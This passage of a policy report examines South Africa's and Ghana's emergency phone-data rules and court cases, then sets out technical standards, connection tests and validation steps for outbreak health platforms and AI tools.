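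This gave the judge her powers in the wrong order, because she could only advise while officials were collecting data and could not give orders until they had stopped. Her appointment was due to end eight weeks after the state of disaster ended, according to Oxford Law Faculty's *Kate O’Regan appointed South Africa’s COVID-19 Designated Judge*. Since the department had six weeks to report, she would have had two weeks to read the report, find its faults and issue directions. If the report was three weeks late, her appointment would already have ended.

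### After the emergency

The state of disaster ended on 5 April 2022, so the department had until 17 May. The Information Regulator, South Africa's data protection authority, had told Parliament in September 2020 that it would check compliance when the emergency ended. The law firm Fasken's *Data Privacy* (2022) records that on 22 April 2022 the regulator publicly asked the department to show that it was complying with the Protection of Personal Information Act, the country's main data protection law.

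Over the following months, the regulator kept asking what had happened to the data, according to Research Professional News. It also asked whether the department had obtained an outside security firm's report on the database's safeguards, as O'Regan had recommended to the health minister. On 20 February 2023, nine months after the deadline, it referred the department to its Enforcement Committee, which considers cases and recommends action. The department had probably not tabled a report in Parliament by then, since such a report would have included most of the information the regulator wanted.

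The department said through a spokesperson that it had destroyed the data, and blamed "miscommunication". If it destroyed everything, it also destroyed the anonymous research copy that the regulation required it to keep. The spokesperson may have meant only the records that identified people.

The referral seems to have had no result. The Information Regulator's *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023) counts six matters referred to the committee that year. It names the four that the committee considered, and the health department is not among them. The committee deferred one of the other two, and the last was withdrawn. The regulator's *Annual Report for 2023/24 Financial Year* names all eleven matters before the committee the following year, and the health department is not among those either. If both reports count matters in the same way, the health department's case was most likely the one withdrawn,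 though neither report confirms this. The regulator's *Enforcement Notices*, a web page that runs to June 2026, lists no notice against the national department, but the page omits at least one notice, to the credit bureau TransUnion, so it isn't conclusive on its own.

The regulator had the power to go further. An enforcement notice has the force of a court order, and ignoring one can bring a fine of up to R10 million or a prison sentence, according to *Information Regulator shares outcomes of complaints investigated and assessments conducted* (Tlakula, 2024). In July 2023 the regulator fined the justice department R5 million for failing to prove that it had renewed its antivirus and other security licences. Fining the department took some independence, because the regulator's own accounts formed part of the department's. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that, by March 2025, the regulator had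 fined no other government department.

Perhaps the regulator accepted the health department's word. It was also busy, with organisations reporting 1,727 data breaches to it in 2023/24, up from 590 the year before. Either way, none of these documents mentions anyone outside the department checking that the data was gone.

### Was the regulation a good one?

Donnelly's most serious objection is that the regulation fixed the dates between which the scheme could run, but not how many days of one patient's movements officials could see. Read literally, it let them follow a person with suspected COVID-19 for as long as the emergency lasted. Donnelly argues that the regulation was lawful only if it implicitly limited officials to past movements over a reasonable number of days before the test, and only for people who had tested positive and whose contacts officials could not reliably trace in another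 way. This reading is sensible, but an official working quickly is unlikely to apply a limit that the regulation doesn't state.

The data were also poorly suited to the task, because a phone mast places a handset only within an area of roughly one to ten square kilometres, which can't show who stood next to whom. Hunter reports in *Don’t impose new health policy until we understand impact of Covid data* that the department shelved phone tracking almost immediately because the data were sensitive enough to worry people and too imprecise to help.

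Donnelly also doubts that promises of anonymity can be kept. One study of movement records found that knowing where a person was at four points in time was enough to single out 95% of people. On the day of South Africa's first case, the health minister withheld the patient's name at a briefing but gave his age, marital status, number of children and recent travel. Within a day the public knew who he was, who his doctor was and which school his children attended. Regulation 11H required officials to "de-identify" the database but set no standard for doing so and named no expert to check the result.

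The regulation also gave people no right to see or correct their records. Phone companies could not appeal against a demand for data, and refusing one was an offence that carried up to six months in prison. The main data protection law offered little help at first, because organisations had until the end of June 2021 to comply with it, almost fifteen months after the regulation took effect.

The regulation had defenders too. *South Africa's COVID-19 Tracing Database*, a 2020 paper in the South African Medical Journal, argued that there were "compelling public health reasons" for the database, which could help with policy as well as tracing, but warned doctors about the privacy risks. Daily Maverick's *Privacy in the pandemic* concluded that health officials had taken privacy seriously and worked hard to protect it. Donnelly and Hunter, both critics of the regulation, count the judge and the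 limits on what the data could be used for as real safeguards. Elsewhere in the region, there were fewer written rules. According to the Media Institute of Southern Africa, the pandemic instruments of Botswana and Zimbabwe had no rules on how to store or destroy personal data.

On balance, the defenders are right about the regulation's text and the critics about how it was carried out. The deadline and the duty to report allowed the regulator to press the department for nine months, but the regulator got little from the department because missing the deadline had no automatic consequence.

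A ministry can also get around a sunset clause, which ends a power on a stated date or event, by writing the same power into permanent law. Shortly before the state of disaster ended, the health department published draft rules for a standing contact-tracing database that would cover about 50 diseases. Hunter pointed out that the list included malaria, which people do not catch from one another, and gonorrhoea, for which contact tracing means listing a patient's sexual partners. Nobody had yet published an assessment of how the COVID-19 database had worked.

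### Ghana's Executive Instrument 63

Ghana's president issued Executive Instrument 63 under a 2008 law on electronic communications, requiring phone companies to supply data for tracing contacts in public health emergencies. Gawu and Mensah (2021), in *COVID-19 Contact Tracing and Privacy Rights in Ghana*, list the required data: the device codes and locations of all subscribers, the numbers they called and the numbers that called them, their roaming records, and the merchant codes of mobile-money operators. The communications minister would choose who held the data. The instrument covered future emergencies as well as COVID-19 and had no end date.

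Gawu and Mensah also doubt that the president had the power to issue the instrument. The 2008 law allows such orders "in aid of law enforcement or national security", and they argue that an epidemic falls under neither. In their view, the law also refers to information about particular users, while the instrument covered everyone. The president could have declared a state of emergency, which would have involved Parliament and the courts, but instead issued an executive instrument, which did not need Parliament's approval.

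Francis Kwarteng Arthur, a lawyer who subscribed to Vodafone and MTN, filed a lawsuit whose defendants included both companies, the National Communications Authority and Kelni GVG, a private company that ran the shared platform for the data. Kelni GVG had asked the networks for information including their subscriber databases and mobile-money transfer data, according to MyJoyOnline's *Lawyer challenges Akufo-Addo’s attempt to secure private information of mobile subscribers*.

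Article 18(2) of Ghana's constitution protects the privacy of communication. It allows interference only "in accordance with law" and where necessary in a free and democratic society, for aims that include protecting health. Courts often test necessity by asking whether a measure is proportionate, meaning that it has a legitimate aim, helps to achieve that aim, is no more intrusive than it needs to be, and does enough good to justify the harm.

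The High Court ruled on 22 July 2021, sixteen months after the president issued the instrument. The appeal judgment, Wood (2023), in *Francis Kwarteng Arthur vrs Ghana Telecom Co. Ltd*, quotes the main passages of the ruling. The High Court held that the instrument was lawful and that personal information "necessary for contact tracing" passed the proportionality test. It rejected the demand for merchant codes as disproportionate to the instrument's purpose and struck out the provisions on mobile money. It also found that the demand for roaming details interfered with subscribers' privacy. It refused to quash the whole instrument because the pandemic was continuing.

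The most useful part of the case for a drafter is the court's approach of testing each item of data against the stated purpose. The court could have taken this further, since it does not strike out call records in any of the quoted passages. Call records show who spoke by phone, which does not expose anyone to COVID-19. They might help tracers identify a patient's friends, but that hardly justifies collecting them for every subscriber in the country.

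The High Court ordered Kelni GVG and the communications authority to pay Arthur 20,000 cedis each, and Vodafone to pay him 10,000. It based the awards on Kelni GVG's request for his mobile-money details in unhashed form, without the scrambling that hides whose they are. The authority appealed, arguing that he had not asked for damages or shown any personal loss.

On 16 February 2023 the Court of Appeal upheld the damages, which it did not find excessive, and ordered the authority to pay another 20,000 cedis in costs. However, it ruled for the authority on the High Court's order that the government amend the instrument within twelve months, holding that the High Court had no jurisdiction to make it. A Ghanaian court can therefore strike down a rule or delete an excessive item from a list of data, but it can't order the executive to write a new rule or add a missing end date itself.

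Modern Ghana reported that the High Court had also ordered the authority to stop collecting subscribers' data and given the government 14 days to delete the data it held. The passages quoted on appeal contain no such order and describe the instrument as still necessary. A ministry should not cite the case as a precedent for deletion based on that report alone.

Ghana's courts have continued to enforce Article 18(2). In February 2026 the Supreme Court found a violation and awarded 10,000 cedis to a customer whose national identity card had been linked to a stranger's phone number, according to Modern Ghana's *Ghana's Supreme Court Strengthens Privacy Rights in Landmark SIM Registration Case*. Awards of this size vindicate the person who sues, but a phone company can easily afford them.

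### What to write next time

| | South Africa: regulation 11H | Ghana: Executive Instrument 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose phone data | People with known or suspected COVID-19, and their contacts | All subscribers |
| What data | Location and movements | Location, call records, device codes, roaming records, mobile-money merchant codes |
| Purpose | Tracing COVID-19 contacts | Tracing contacts in any public health emergency |
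| Who holds the data | Health department | A body chosen by the communications minister |
| End date | End of the state of disaster, plus six weeks to delete | None |
| Overseer | Retired judge, with weekly reports | None named |
| Result | Department shelved phone tracking early and later said it had destroyed the data | High Court struck out mobile-money details and awarded damages |

South Africa wrote better rules, but Ghana's were enforced more firmly because of one determined lawyer. A country drafting emergency data powers for Ebola or an unknown virus could borrow from both. Lawmakers need to settle five points before the emergency, while there is still time to debate them.

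1. **Purpose.** Name the task as well as the disease. "Combating COVID-19" could justify almost anything, but "through the contact tracing process" rules out using the data to police quarantine. On Donnelly's reading it also rules out modelling the epidemic with anonymous phone data. If the ministry wants to do that, the text should say so.

2. **Data list.** Close the list, and write next to each item why tracers need it. Set a window for each person. People with Ebola become infectious when symptoms start, so a search for their contacts can begin on that day. Delete a person's location data if the test comes back negative.

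3. **Time limit.** Use a calendar date, and let only Parliament extend it. South Africa's deadline depended on a state of disaster that the responsible minister kept extending. Give every record its own expiry date too, so that data from the first month don't survive until the last.

4. **Independent overseer.** Let the overseer stop a search while it is happening, and require officials to give reasons as well as names. The appointment should end when the overseer has approved the final report, however late that report is.

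5. **Proof of deletion.** Require a list of every copy, including backups and copies held by contractors, and have someone outside the ministry check it. Australia's privacy regulator did not rely on a letter. It carried out a formal assessment of how the operator of the country's COVID-19 app retained and deleted data, as the OAIC's *COVIDSafe Report November 2021–May 2022* (2022) describes. If the proof is late, the ministry's right to collect more data under the power should lapse.

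The duty to delete should also apply wherever the data are sent. In South Africa, this duty applied mainly to one named database. But community health workers had screened over 11 million people at their doors and uploaded symptoms and household locations to a central database, which regulation 11H does not mention. Data sent to a neighbouring country need a separate agreement.

The overseer is the hardest part for a poor country to copy. South Africa had a retired constitutional judge and a regulator with a budget of about R100 million, and still could not establish what had happened to the data. A ministry without either should rely more on software that deletes data by default. South Africa's COVID Alert app stored random codes from nearby phones on the user's phone for 14 days and never identified anyone. Such apps miss people who have no smartphone, and Hunter found little evidence that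 this one worked. But automatic deletion would also suit an ordinary contact list. A database could erase a healthy Ebola contact's phone location data soon after the 21-day follow-up, without waiting for an order.

### Training a model on emergency data

Regulation 11H does not mention training a model, so whether the department could have used the data for that depends on the regulation's purpose clauses. During the emergency, it could probably have used test results and contact lists to train a model that ranked which COVID-19 contacts tracers should visit first. It could not have used phone locations to train a model that forecast the epidemic, because forecasting is not contact tracing. A model for Ebola would also have been outside the regulation's purpose.

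After the emergency, the regulation allowed only research, study and teaching, and only with de-identified data. Developing a model and publishing its error rate is research, but using the same model in a hospital to decide who gets a bed is health care, which the clause does not seem to cover. A company that sold the model would have an even weaker case. Ghana's instrument, by contrast, is too broad. It covers any future public health emergency, so a ministry could argue that training a contact-tracing model for the next one was always part of the instrument's purpose. The main obstacle to that argument would be the constitutional test of necessity.

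Donnelly argues that officials should delete any location data they collected beyond what tracing required, and should not pass them to researchers. Nor should anyone use such data to train AI models. If Kelni GVG had trained a model on mobile-money records before July 2021, the High Court's ruling would have left the model unchanged, even though it removed those records from the instrument.

Training copies information from the records into the model's internal numbers, where it remains even if an official deletes the database the next day. How much someone could learn about one patient from the model depends on its type. A formula with ten numbers, fitted to 40,000 patients, contains almost nothing about any one of them. Some simple programs compare each new patient with stored past cases, so the model contains the records themselves. A large language model trained further on case notes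 falls in between. It does not store the notes as a file, but it may reproduce a passage word for word. Even without a name, that passage can identify a patient if it mentions a rare disease in a small village.

The dependable way to remove a person's influence from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that person's records. Developers can also try to adjust the finished model, which takes less computing, but an overseer would need evidence that the adjustment had worked. A certificate that the ministry has wiped its database does not show whether the deleted records still influence the model.

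A drafter has three main options. The law can forbid training on records that identify people. This is easy to enforce, but it rules out some useful tools, since a model that predicts which contacts will fall ill has to learn from records of individual contacts. The law can also treat the model as a copy of the records and require both to be deleted on the same date. Or it can let the ministry keep the model if independent testers fail to extract personal details from it.

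Deletion on the same date is the best default, with the test as an exception that the overseer must approve. Settings kept from an earlier outbreak helped the DRC to start quickly in 2026, and a ministry that deletes its models may have to begin the next outbreak without them. But a forecasting model that uses weekly district totals seldom needs records of individuals, so the ministry can usually keep it. A triage model can often learn from symptoms and outcomes without names, dates of birth or villages, though someone still has to check that the remaining details don't identify anyone. A model trained on people's movements is the hardest to make anonymous, and South Africa's evidence suggests that contact tracers would miss it the least.

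Each of these options requires officials to know which models exist. The law should therefore require the ministry to keep a register from the first day of the emergency, recording what data went into each model, who trained it and who received a copy. If the ministry starts the register only when the emergency ends, it will have to rely on its contractors' own accounts of what they built.

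## Setting technical standards for platforms used in outbreaks

Even when the law lets a ministry collect a patient's test result, somebody often has to retype it into the patient's record. A German-funded programme tried to improve this in Ghana, Malawi and Sierra Leone by helping health ministries write detailed specifications for vaccination and pregnancy records. Dörner, Arko-Mensah and colleagues (2025) evaluated the programme in *Process Evaluation of the Digital Innovation in Pandemic Control (DIPC) Initiative*, using documents and 12 interviews. All three countries finished their specifications, but none got separate systems to exchange data in a standard format before the project ended. Interviewees in Sierra Leone rated the country's interoperability at "one out of ten".

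A technical standard has little effect if platforms can go live without meeting it, so a ministry needs requirements that testers can check and must be willing to refuse a connection to any platform that fails.

### One blood sample

Suppose a nurse near the Congolese border takes blood from a woman with a fever and sends it to a provincial laboratory. Two other women in the district share her name, and the phone number she gave is her brother's, so the laboratory needs another way to identify her. If the country issues health numbers, the nurse records the woman's. If not, a case number will do, as long as it starts with a country code so that nobody confuses Uganda's case 1042 with the DRC's. The nurse also sticks a barcode on the tube and scans it into the woman's record before the sample leaves.

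Ethiopia used barcodes to record COVID-19 test results. Laboratory staff scanned the tube and typed "N" or "P", and the software updated the person's record and sent them a text message. It also alerted the response team if the result was positive. DHIS2 (2022) reports that this cut data entry from several minutes per result to seconds.

Each clinic also needs an identifier. *Migration from Epi Info to District Health Information Software 2*, by Adegoke, Rachlin and colleagues, describes a March 2023 meeting to connect seven countries' surveillance data to a regional DHIS2 platform, where the countries reported that the names of their data fields and reporting units often did not match. A ministry should publish a single list of facilities, each with its own number, and keep it current during an outbreak, when treatment centres open in tents and close within months.

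At the laboratory, an analyser tests the sample and sends the result as an electronic message. *On Lab Integration* (Mamo, 2023) explains that no universal standard governs these messages. Some analysers use a manufacturer's private format. Others use different releases of HL7 version 2, an older family of health messages, with local variations. Manufacturers can be slow to share their manuals, and engineers have no simulator, so they have to sit beside the analyser to test a link.

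A ministry can require a program that translates data between an analyser and the case database, even though it can't change how manufacturers build analysers. Developers at the University of Dar es Salaam wrote one for GeneXpert machines. According to DHIS2, it sends tuberculosis results to patients' records in DHIS2 Tracker.

The message also needs a code for the test, and a poorly chosen code can hide an outbreak. For the 20 samples that tested negative in Bunia in May 2026, an entry of "Ebola: negative" would not show that nobody had yet tested them for Bundibugyo virus. The code should identify both the virus and the method. Codes in LOINC, an international catalogue of laboratory tests, can do this. The diagnosis needs a separate code from ICD-11, WHO's classification of diseases. Global.health's *Ebola*, a public case list, labels the 2026 outbreak 1D60.00, the ICD-11 code for Bundibugyo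 virus disease.

A case database has to check each test result before filing it. When COVID-19 cases surged in Rwanda in late 2021, developers put a program between the test machines and DHIS2, the case database. The program checked the dates and showed a red warning if a sample's code did not match or if nobody had requested the test. DHIS2's *Integrating laboratory COVID-19 testing results with Tracker in Rwanda* (2022) credits the program with much faster results but gives no figures.

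Platforms should record more than one date for each test result. ASLM's *Electronic Return of Results* (2024) divides the path of an HIV test into six steps, from taking the sample to telling the patient, and a time stamp at each step would show where results are delayed. For an outbreak, the record should at least separate the dates of first symptoms, sampling, testing and data entry. A chart by date of first symptoms would have spread the cases in the DRC's false spike of 22 July 2026 over the weeks when people fell ill.

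A dashboard counts a patient as a confirmed case if the patient's record meets the national definition, so every system that feeds the total has to use the same definition. The health ministry should also publish its totals in a file that other software can read. The independent *Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak Dashboard* gets its Congolese figures from a repository that compiles official PDF reports and its Ugandan figures from an image that WHO publishes, and digits can be misread in each conversion.

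A forecasting model uses the same records, but its developers also need to know what the database contained on each past day. If staff overwrite old entries, the developers will train the model on records that took weeks to complete, then run it on today's incomplete ones. The platform should therefore keep the old value and record the time of the change whenever somebody corrects a result.

Access rights apply at every step. The laboratory technician needs the barcode and the test request but not the woman's list of contacts, and the forecasting model needs her district and dates but not her name. Kenya already requires platforms to give each user only the minimum data their role requires, under *The Digital Health (Health Information Management Procedures) Regulations, 2025* (Kenya Gazette, 2025). A ministry can apply the same rule to the account a model uses to read the database.

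### HL7 FHIR and WHO's SMART Guidelines

HL7 FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a common format for exchanging health records. It divides a record into units called resources. A patient's details go into a Patient resource, information about their blood sample into a Specimen resource, and the test result into an Observation resource that refers to the other two. Because the fields have fixed names, a receiving program can find the test code and sampling time in the same place whichever laboratory sent the record.

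FHIR leaves many choices open so that it can serve every country. One system may send a clinic's name where another sends its number, and both messages can be valid. A country therefore needs a national implementation guide that lists the required fields and the permitted codes. The country should also choose one version of FHIR, since its systems may use several. Kenyan systems, for example, use three.

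PATH's *Assessment of Vaccine-Preventable Disease Surveillance Information Systems in Select African Countries* (2025) found that few of the 23 countries it covered had widely adopted FHIR or ADX, a related format for aggregate data. Ethiopia scored 2.00 for using and reporting data, which PATH gives to established systems, but only 0.25 for interoperability. Guinea scored 2.00 and 0.75 on the same measures. Reports evidently get through in both countries, so staff must be doing by hand much of what connected software would do.

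A more recent survey, published in 2026 by the software company Firely and HL7 International, which publishes FHIR, is more positive. Uganda's law requires FHIR and sets a deadline, and the country has a widely used national guide and a live server that supplies standard codes. Kenya and Nigeria also require FHIR, but neither has set a deadline or imposes fines, and both are still writing their guides. Togo's regulations do not mention FHIR. Each country profile relies on very few people. Those for Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria each name only one contributor, and Uganda's works for the health ministry, which has an interest in the results.

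Even correctly formatted FHIR messages can have empty fields. AFENET, a network that trains field epidemiologists, reports that teams searching hospital records for Ebola cases in Uganda in 2026 often found contact details missing, including in digital records. A standard for outbreaks should make a few fields compulsory, such as a phone number or a named relative, and let staff enter "unknown" so that they don't invent an answer to complete the form.

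AI may make technical standards less necessary, since a language model can read a badly formatted message and guess what the fields mean. Kenya's contributor to the survey expects AI to speed up the conversion of data to FHIR, while Uganda's contributor worries that enthusiasm for AI will slow work on structured data. Both could be right. If a model suggests that one laboratory's "EBV-B" corresponds to a particular national code, a person can check the suggestion once and store it. If a model interprets every message afresh, it could misread "EBV", which in medicine more often means Epstein-Barr virus, and nobody could check every interpretation.

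WHO's SMART Guidelines turn written WHO recommendations into a form that health software can use, in five layers. The first is the text of the recommendation, such as advice to isolate a person who develops a fever after contact with an Ebola patient. The second, a Digital Adaptation Kit, uses documents and spreadsheets to specify what data the software must collect and what rule it should apply. Developers turn this into machine-readable code in the third layer and working reference software in the fourth. The fifth layer contains trained models.

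Ethiopia, Ghana, Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe have adapted WHO's digital adaptation kits to their national guidelines, starting with antenatal care and family planning. *Implementation of WHO SMART Guidelines-Digital Adaptation Kits in Pathfinder Countries in Africa* (Muliokela, Banda and colleagues) describes how local teams compare each data field and decision rule with national practice, log every change, and have the authorities approve the result. Officials at first found the kits abstract and expected to receive an app. But the comparison showed where national protocols differed from WHO's, which is useful even if no software follows.

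In the German-funded pilots, progress stopped at the second layer. Developers called the specifications "too theoretical", and in Malawi they had to visit clinics repeatedly to learn how staff worked. Programmers in Ghana and Malawi then wrote many requirements straight into their own software, skipping the shared machine-readable layer that would have let other systems reuse them. Dörner and colleagues recommend filling this gap with worked examples, code lists and test cases, and involving software developers from the start. This is also good advice for outbreak software. A ministry that can afford only part of the SMART approach should probably pay for the second-layer spreadsheets and a set of test cases, because a supplier can build from the spreadsheets and the ministry can use the test cases to check the work.

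### Working without a signal

In 2022, every official whom WHO's Africa office interviewed about COVID-19 vaccination records cited unreliable internet. In December 2026, WHO still listed mobile network problems among the constraints on the Ebola response. A platform for outbreaks should therefore let health workers open, add and edit records for at least several days without a connection. Mali's surveillance system already lets staff report offline, according to PATH.

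Devices that work offline may hold conflicting entries when they reconnect. Suppose two contact tracers visit the same man on the same day. One records a fever at 9 a.m., and the other records no fever at 4 p.m. Many programs keep the entry that arrives last, which might be the morning one if the first tracer took longer to find a signal. Keeping the entry with the latest tablet timestamp is only a little better, since a tablet's clock may be wrong.

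When two tracers update the same contact's record offline, the safest rule for combining their entries depends on the field. Two temperature readings are separate observations, so the platform should keep both. If the tracers enter different addresses, it should keep both and ask a supervisor to choose. If either tracer records a symptom of Ebola, the contact should stay on the list for urgent follow-up until someone resolves the conflict, because an unnecessary visit does far less harm than a missed case. Devices also need to create unique record numbers while offline, which they can do by generating long random ones.

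The ministry should test the software on the cheapest phone that its staff carry, with the storage nearly full. People with basic handsets can send short alerts by text message or USSD menu. The paper form should have the same fields in the same order as the screen, and a stock of printed barcodes lets a clinic keep matching tubes to patients during a power cut. Someone should also be assigned to enter the paper records later, with the dates of both the visit and the entry.

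Local languages are easier to support if the platform stores each symptom as a code and translates only what appears on the screen. A nurse who taps "fièvre" and a volunteer who taps "homa", the Swahili word for fever, then produce the same entry. PATH placed 14 of the 23 countries it assessed at its lowest level in an area that includes multilingual software. Free text is harder to support, and if a model translates it, the platform should keep the original words so that a speaker of the language can check the translation.

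### Extra requirements for AI

A model's output can change when its supplier updates it, when someone edits its instructions or when a patient's record changes. To investigate a bad recommendation, staff need to know which of these happened. For every output, the platform should record the model's exact version, the input, the output, the time and what the user did next. For language models, it should also record the instructions and any documents retrieved. The output needs to be saved along with the input because the same version of a model can give different answers to the same question.

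Kenya's regulations come close to this by requiring platforms to keep a tamper-proof log of every user's actions, with user IDs and time stamps, for at least 20 years. A ministry could also require the log to record the model's version and input. Text takes up little storage. At an assumed two kilobytes each, the 194,768 alerts that one Congolese health zone received during the 2018–2020 epidemic would take up about 390 megabytes. The same number of X-rays at ten megabytes each would need about two terabytes.

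Privacy is the harder problem, because a log of inputs is another copy of the patients' data. Keeping that log for 20 years would undermine a law that requires the ministry to delete emergency data within weeks. One compromise is to keep full inputs until the deletion deadline, and then only the version, the output and details that can't identify anyone. Investigators could no longer rerun old cases after that, so they would have to examine serious complaints before the deadline.

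Platforms should also show how uncertain their outputs are. A forecast of "40 to 220 cases next week" gives an official better grounds for ordering beds than "130 cases". A triage score should come with a list of missing inputs, and if essential inputs are missing, the platform should give no score. A model can still show a narrow range that is wrong, and detecting this requires a separate test of its accuracy.

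Staff must be able to work without the AI model. If the model's server is down, the case form must still save, and the platform should sort alerts by a simple rule, such as reported deaths first and then the oldest alerts. The database must also store the model's suggestions separately from the nurse's findings. Otherwise, a later developer may mistake those suggestions for diagnoses and train a new model on them.

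### The connection test

Of the countries discussed here, Kenya has the most complete written rules for approving digital health products before use. Under its 2025 regulations, a health facility may not use a product until the Digital Health Agency has certified it. The supplier first reports on its own compliance. The agency then tests the product, lists any faults, and refuses a certificate if the supplier doesn't fix them. A certificate lasts two years, with yearly audits.

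Xinhua's *Kenya launches frameworks to drive digital health adoption* (2025) reported that the government launched the certification framework in August 2025. But in the 2026 FHIR survey, Kenya's contributor said the country was still "exploring" a certification and conformance process. He may have meant only the part that concerns FHIR, but in either case building the test has taken longer than writing the rule.

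A basic test need not be elaborate. The ministry sets up a copy of its national system filled with invented patients, connects the new platform to it, and runs cases like these:

| What the tester does | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Sends a positive result with a known barcode | The result appears in the right record, and the laboratory gets a receipt |
| Sends the same message again | The record still shows one result |
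| Sends a result for one of two women with the same name | Only the woman whose barcode matches receives it |
| Sends an unknown barcode | The platform holds the result, warns the laboratory and creates no new patient |
| Sends a result dated before the sample | The platform rejects it and gives the reason |
| Sends a negative result from a test that cannot detect the outbreak virus | The patient remains a suspected case |
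| Corrects a positive result to negative | The record keeps both entries, and the confirmed total falls by one |
| Uploads 300 results from last month | The chart by date of symptoms shows no new spike today |
| Edits one contact's address on two offline tablets, then reconnects them | Both versions survive, and a supervisor gets a warning |
| Logs in as a tracer from another district | The record stays closed, and the log shows the attempt |
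| Switches off the model | Staff can still save, open and sort every case |
| Removes an essential input and asks for a score | The screen names the missing input and gives no score |
| Picks one of last week's model outputs | Staff can retrieve the model version and the input behind it |

A platform that fails any test cannot connect, but its supplier gets the reason and can try again. Suppliers should know the kinds of test cases in advance, but the tester should change the names, dates and codes each time so that nobody can write software that passes only the published examples. The last three rows apply only to AI health platforms.

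A two-year certificate lasts too long for software that changes every month. The ministry should repeat the test after each update that affects data exchange or the model, and automate as many test cases as possible to keep this affordable. Countries without a testing team could use the Pan-African Standards and Interoperability Lab in Rwanda, where ministries and developers can test products against FHIR and related standards. HELINA's *Pan African Standards and Interoperability Lab (SIL-Africa)* describes these services but not how many products have passed or failed.

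### One national platform or many connected ones

One argument for a single platform is that it avoids the work of linking separate systems. If six systems each exchange data directly with every other, developers must build and maintain 15 links. A shared platform needs no such links and requires only one support team and one set of training materials. AHOP (2024), a research platform hosted by WHO's Africa office, attributes much of the continent's fragmentation to investment in pilots that rarely grow. Malawi adopted a policy of putting its national system first and achieved strong integration within it, but links to outside systems were still only planned when the pilots ended.

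In Ghana, different authorities ran separate systems for routine data, surveillance, disease control and supplies. Dörner and colleagues found that the country had the technical skill to connect them, but that competing mandates and friction between the health ministry and the Ghana Health Service hindered the work, problems that better message formats would not have solved.

Still, countries that share a platform also need shared identifiers. By February 2024, 29 of the 47 countries in the WHO African Region had fully introduced the DHIS2 package for weekly disease totals, but only two had transferred data to the regional DHIS2 platform. Adegoke and colleagues explain that even a transfer from one DHIS2 system to another requires someone to match names and codes. Many more countries now report, but WHO's regional data hub still relied on some manual uploads in 2025, according to the WHO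 Regional Office for Africa's *Progress report on Regional Data Hub* (2025).

Not everybody will use the ministry's platform, either. Laboratories work in different ways, and Mamo warns that they tend to abandon software that forces one routine on them. Private hospitals buy their own systems, and a private hospital admitted Uganda's first known Ebola patient of 2026. Relying on a single platform also creates a risk that every site will lose service at the same time.

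Most countries would do best with one national platform for outbreak cases, connected to a small number of laboratory and hospital systems through a central exchange. The ministry should own the lists of patients, facilities and codes whichever software it uses, because it needs them to change platforms later. A country with very few developers can start with the single platform and add connections one at a time. Even there, AI models should connect as separate services so that the ministry can replace a model without replacing the database.

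### Strict standards and speed

Strict standards would have kept out some useful tools in 2020. Guinea ran part of its COVID-19 package on an outdated version of DHIS2 for ten months, and a rule requiring the current version would have excluded that part. Building a full set of standards during an outbreak is also unrealistic. Dörner and colleagues cite research suggesting that successful digital health projects take five to seven years.

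Ministries can safely relax a requirement at first if what is missing can be added later. A programmer can convert a spreadsheet to FHIR later, but nobody can recover a barcode that a nurse never attached or a sampling date that she never wrote down, or work out which version of a model produced an unlogged score. Ministries should therefore require identifiers, dates, test codes, access controls, AI logs and the ability to switch a model off from the first day. FHIR messages, automatic links and secondary languages can wait, and laboratories can send spreadsheets with fixed columns in the meantime.

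The postponed requirements need a deadline and a credible penalty for missing it. Officials are unlikely to disconnect a working laboratory system during an epidemic, and suppliers know this. A ministry could instead bar a late supplier from extending its platform to new districts, which would give the supplier a reason to meet the requirements while care continues uninterrupted.

The ministry can avoid much of the delay by testing common connections before an outbreak. During the 2026 Ebola response, Africa CDC delivered nine GeneXpert machines and deployed a DHIS2 toolkit, according to HEJNU's *Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak tops 2400 cases as DRC response faces mounting pressure*. A ministry that had already approved a link like Tanzania's between GeneXpert and Tracker would only have to check each new machine's settings and test codes and send a few sample results through the link.

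## Testing and approving AI tools for outbreak use

A connection test can show that a platform files a result under the right patient, but not whether its model correctly classified that patient as low-risk. To check that, testers have to run the model on people with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses, starting in conditions where a wrong answer can't hurt anyone. This testing usually has four steps.

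| Step | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on local past data | Testers run a fixed version of the model on old records from the country's own clinics | How often the model errs on recorded patients, and in which groups | How it copes with live data, or what staff do with its answers |
| Silent running | The model receives live data, but nobody treating the patients sees its output | Whether it works with late, missing and misspelt entries, and how many alerts it would raise | Whether its advice changes care |
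| Supervised use | Some staff see the output and check it, while others work without it | Whether decisions and patients' health improve | Rare harms, or results in clinics with less support |
| Wider use | More sites join in stages | Rare harms, and differences between places | What would have happened without the tool, unless some sites join later and serve as a comparison |

Testing tools on past data takes few resources and should eliminate most of the bad ones. Testers need records that the developers have never seen, preferably from a later month and another province, because a model can do well on patients like those in its training data and badly on others. They should also try a simple rule on the same records, such as asking about fever and contact with a sick person. If the rule finds as many cases as the model does, the ministry can stop testing the model.

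In the first weeks of an outbreak there may be no local records to test on, but written cases are a partial substitute. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* compares language models with clinicians on cases from Kenya. It cites a similar study in Rwanda, where the models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on a five-point scale. The models' scores fell by 0.2 to 0.3 points when the cases were in Kinyarwanda, but were still higher than the clinicians'. Written cases overstate how well a model would do with real patients, though, because the writer has already decided which facts matter, while a patient may not mention an important one, such as having attended a funeral where they could have been infected.

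Silent running avoids this problem by using real consultations. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned observational study in two Rwandan districts, using transcribed recordings of community health workers talking to patients. Patients in such a study get their ordinary care, and researchers can compare the model's answer with the health worker's.

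Hiding an AI tool's output from clinic staff during testing raises an ethical problem in an outbreak. If the tool flags a man in the waiting room as probably having Ebola, the testers can't ignore it. The protocol should name a doctor outside the clinic who sees the most urgent flags and can phone the nurse. This makes the comparison slightly less reliable, but that is acceptable.

### What a flag is worth

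Suppose a tool screens 10,000 people for an infection. It has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of infected people) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of uninfected people). The chance that a flagged person is infected depends on prevalence, the share of people screened who have the infection.

| | 20% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people | 2,000 | 100 |
| Infected and flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
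| Infected but missed | 200 | 10 |
| Not infected but flagged | 800 | 990 |
| All flags | 2,600 | 1,080 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 8% |

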